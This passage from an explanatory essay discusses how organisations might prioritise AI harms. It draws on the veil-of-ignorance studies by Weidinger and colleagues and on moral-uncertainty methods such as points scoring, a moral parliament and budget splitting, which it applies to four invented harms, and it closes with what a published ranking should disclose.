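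Public fear is a poor guide to dividing a budget among AI harms. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Americans fear what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they fear climate change. That could be a reason to spend more on AI harms overall, but it doesn't help choose between deepfakes and pandemics. A citizens' assembly can do better than a poll because its members have time to hear evidence and change their minds, though a small group may still leave out the people a harm affects most.

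### Choosing without knowing one's own position

People choosing principles may favour ones that suit them. To counter this, the philosopher John Rawls proposed that they imagine choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in five online studies. They recruited 2,508 people in the UK and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields, some with many more trees than others. A bigger harvest earned a bigger bonus. The other three players were computer programs, although most participants believed they were human.

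An AI assistant would help with the harvest, and the participant chose one of two rules for it. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players in the best fields, or it could help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants chose behind the veil, before they learned which field they had, while the rest already knew. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the disadvantaged.

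| Study | People recruited | Version | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Live game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Players knew the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

If half of the people who knew their position had chosen to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did so.

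The researchers then gave participants a new field at random and asked them to choose again. In Study 2, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now have lost money by it. Of these participants, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their rule, compared with 30% of the others. In Study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitudes to risk for only 6.5%, so caution doesn't seem to explain most of those choices.

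These results give some support to the principle of helping the worst off. Participants could not have chosen it to benefit themselves, and many still accepted it when it put them at a disadvantage. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a philosophy text, grants that the veil can make people ignore too much of the real world, but defends it as a check on personal bias.

An impartial choice can still be wrong, however. The economist John Harsanyi also argued from behind a veil, and concluded that people would maximise the total benefit. In 2019 experiments that Weidinger and colleagues cite, Huang, Greene and Bazerman found that the veil made people favour the greater good. Other researchers found support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total, an option that Weidinger and colleagues did not offer. So the result seems to depend on the options offered. It may also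 depend on the wording, because the effect disappeared in a study of 235 people where the rules had no descriptions. A study of that size could have missed a modest effect, though.

The result is also hard to apply to AI harms. The participants shared out extra trees, and nobody faced a small chance of death. Taken literally, their preferred rule would put the benefits agency's chatbot first among the four invented harms compared earlier, because its victims were the worst off to begin with. None of the four principles put it first. The researchers make only modest claims for their method, saying in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* that the question of how to choose values fairly is "still left open".

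### Acting when the principles disagree

Even a body with clear authority may be unsure which principle is right, a problem philosophers call moral uncertainty. The four invented harms were wrong chatbot answers that slightly harm a million people (A), sexual deepfakes (B), poor service for badly-off benefit claimants (C) and a 2% chance of an engineered pandemic (D). Here a harm scores three points each time it ranks first under a principle, two for second, one for third and none for last.

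| Principle | Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected loss | D, A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Priority to the worse off | D, C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest final loss | D, B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Largest expected loss | B, C, A, D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total points | D, C, B, A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

A natural response is to weight each theory by one's credence in it (one's confidence that it is true) and choose the option with the best average. The main problem is that the theories have no common unit. D scores 1,400,000 by total expected loss but only 70 by largest final loss. If the organisation averaged the raw numbers, the principle with the largest numbers would determine almost every choice. A theory that includes 10²⁴ future people could dominate even if the organisation were only 1% confident in it.

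The points avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the harms, but they don't reflect how far apart the harms are. The organisation could instead set each principle's top score at 100 and scale its other scores in proportion. With equal credence in all four principles, D then averages 75, B 56, A 28 and C 26. D still comes first, but C falls from second place to last.

Points have another flaw, which is that removing one harm from the list can change the order of the others. C was ahead of B when A was on the list. If another charity deals with A, and the organisation ranks only the other three harms with two, one and zero points, B and C tie at three points each.

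The result also depends on which principles get a vote. If an analyst listed three versions of the last principle as separate theories, its ranking would count three times and B would come first, with 11 points to C's 10, D's 9 and A's 6. A critic might say that the first two principles should share one vote because both add up losses across people. With the original four rankings, that would put D first with 6 points, followed by B with 5, C with 4.5 and A with 2.5. Deciding which principles get a vote is therefore a normative choice, and whoever makes it needs the same authority as someone who picks a single principle.

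Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a moral parliament, in which each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, so they can give way on matters they care little about in return for support on those they care about most. With four equal delegations, D wins easily. If there is money to address a second harm, the delegations' next choices are A, C, B and B. Delegates for the last principle, who care far more about B than about anything else, might promise to support A next year in return for a vote for B now.

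The outcome depends on the imaginary parliament's voting rules, so someone who wants a particular result can choose the rules that produce it. If each delegation votes once for its favourite, B wins the second place with two votes out of four. If the chair eliminates A first, B and C tie.

An organisation can also divide its money between outlooks and spend each share on the project that ranks highest under that outlook. With equal shares, D would get three quarters of the budget and B one quarter. This makes sense when part of the money achieves part of the benefit, so that a quarter of the budget would protect about 1,250 of the 5,000 women in B. But if the pandemic programme works only with full funding, three quarters of the money would achieve nothing, and funding one project completely might be better under every outlook. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't split the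 decision in this way.

The most cautious method keeps only the priorities that every principle supports. Here that leaves almost nothing, because the four principles do not all agree on the order of any two harms. Adding more principles can only reduce agreement, and a single eccentric principle can block a priority that all the others share. The organisation can still use the method to rule out some harms as the top priority. None of the four principles puts A or C first, so it only has to choose between D and B.

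Splitting the budget is probably the best of these methods for a funder whose projects can grow gradually, because it doesn't require a common unit or an imaginary negotiation. The funder still has to justify the size of the shares. All four methods were designed for a single decision-maker who is unsure which theory is right. They fit a disagreement between citizens less well, because people who lose a vote can reasonably ask for a hearing, an appeal or another vote later.

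### What a published ranking should disclose

Readers can't challenge a value judgement they don't know about. The table below shows what an organisation might publish if it ranked the four harms by total expected loss.

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Harms considered | Four, with all sexual deepfakes in one entry |
| Victims counted | People alive now, but not animals, AI systems or future generations |
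| Severity | Loss of wellbeing, with a deepfake at 60 points and a death at 70 |
| Evidence | A 2% chance of a pandemic, with its source, date and plausible range |
| Principle | Total expected loss, and the reason for choosing it |
| Cost | The same for each harm |
| What would change the order | A comes first if the chance of a pandemic is below 1.43%; B comes first by largest expected loss |
| Decision-makers | Who they are, who chose and paid them, whom they consulted and who disagreed |

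Saeri and colleagues already do much of this. They published their data and named their funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the study's design. They also warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below a 10% chance of catastrophe. Anthropic, by contrast, has not published the weights in its harm framework.

A company can publish how many deepfakes it considers as bad as a death without helping attackers. If it worries that publishing its priorities would show attackers which dangers it guards against least, that is a good reason to show the details of some safeguards only to a regulator.
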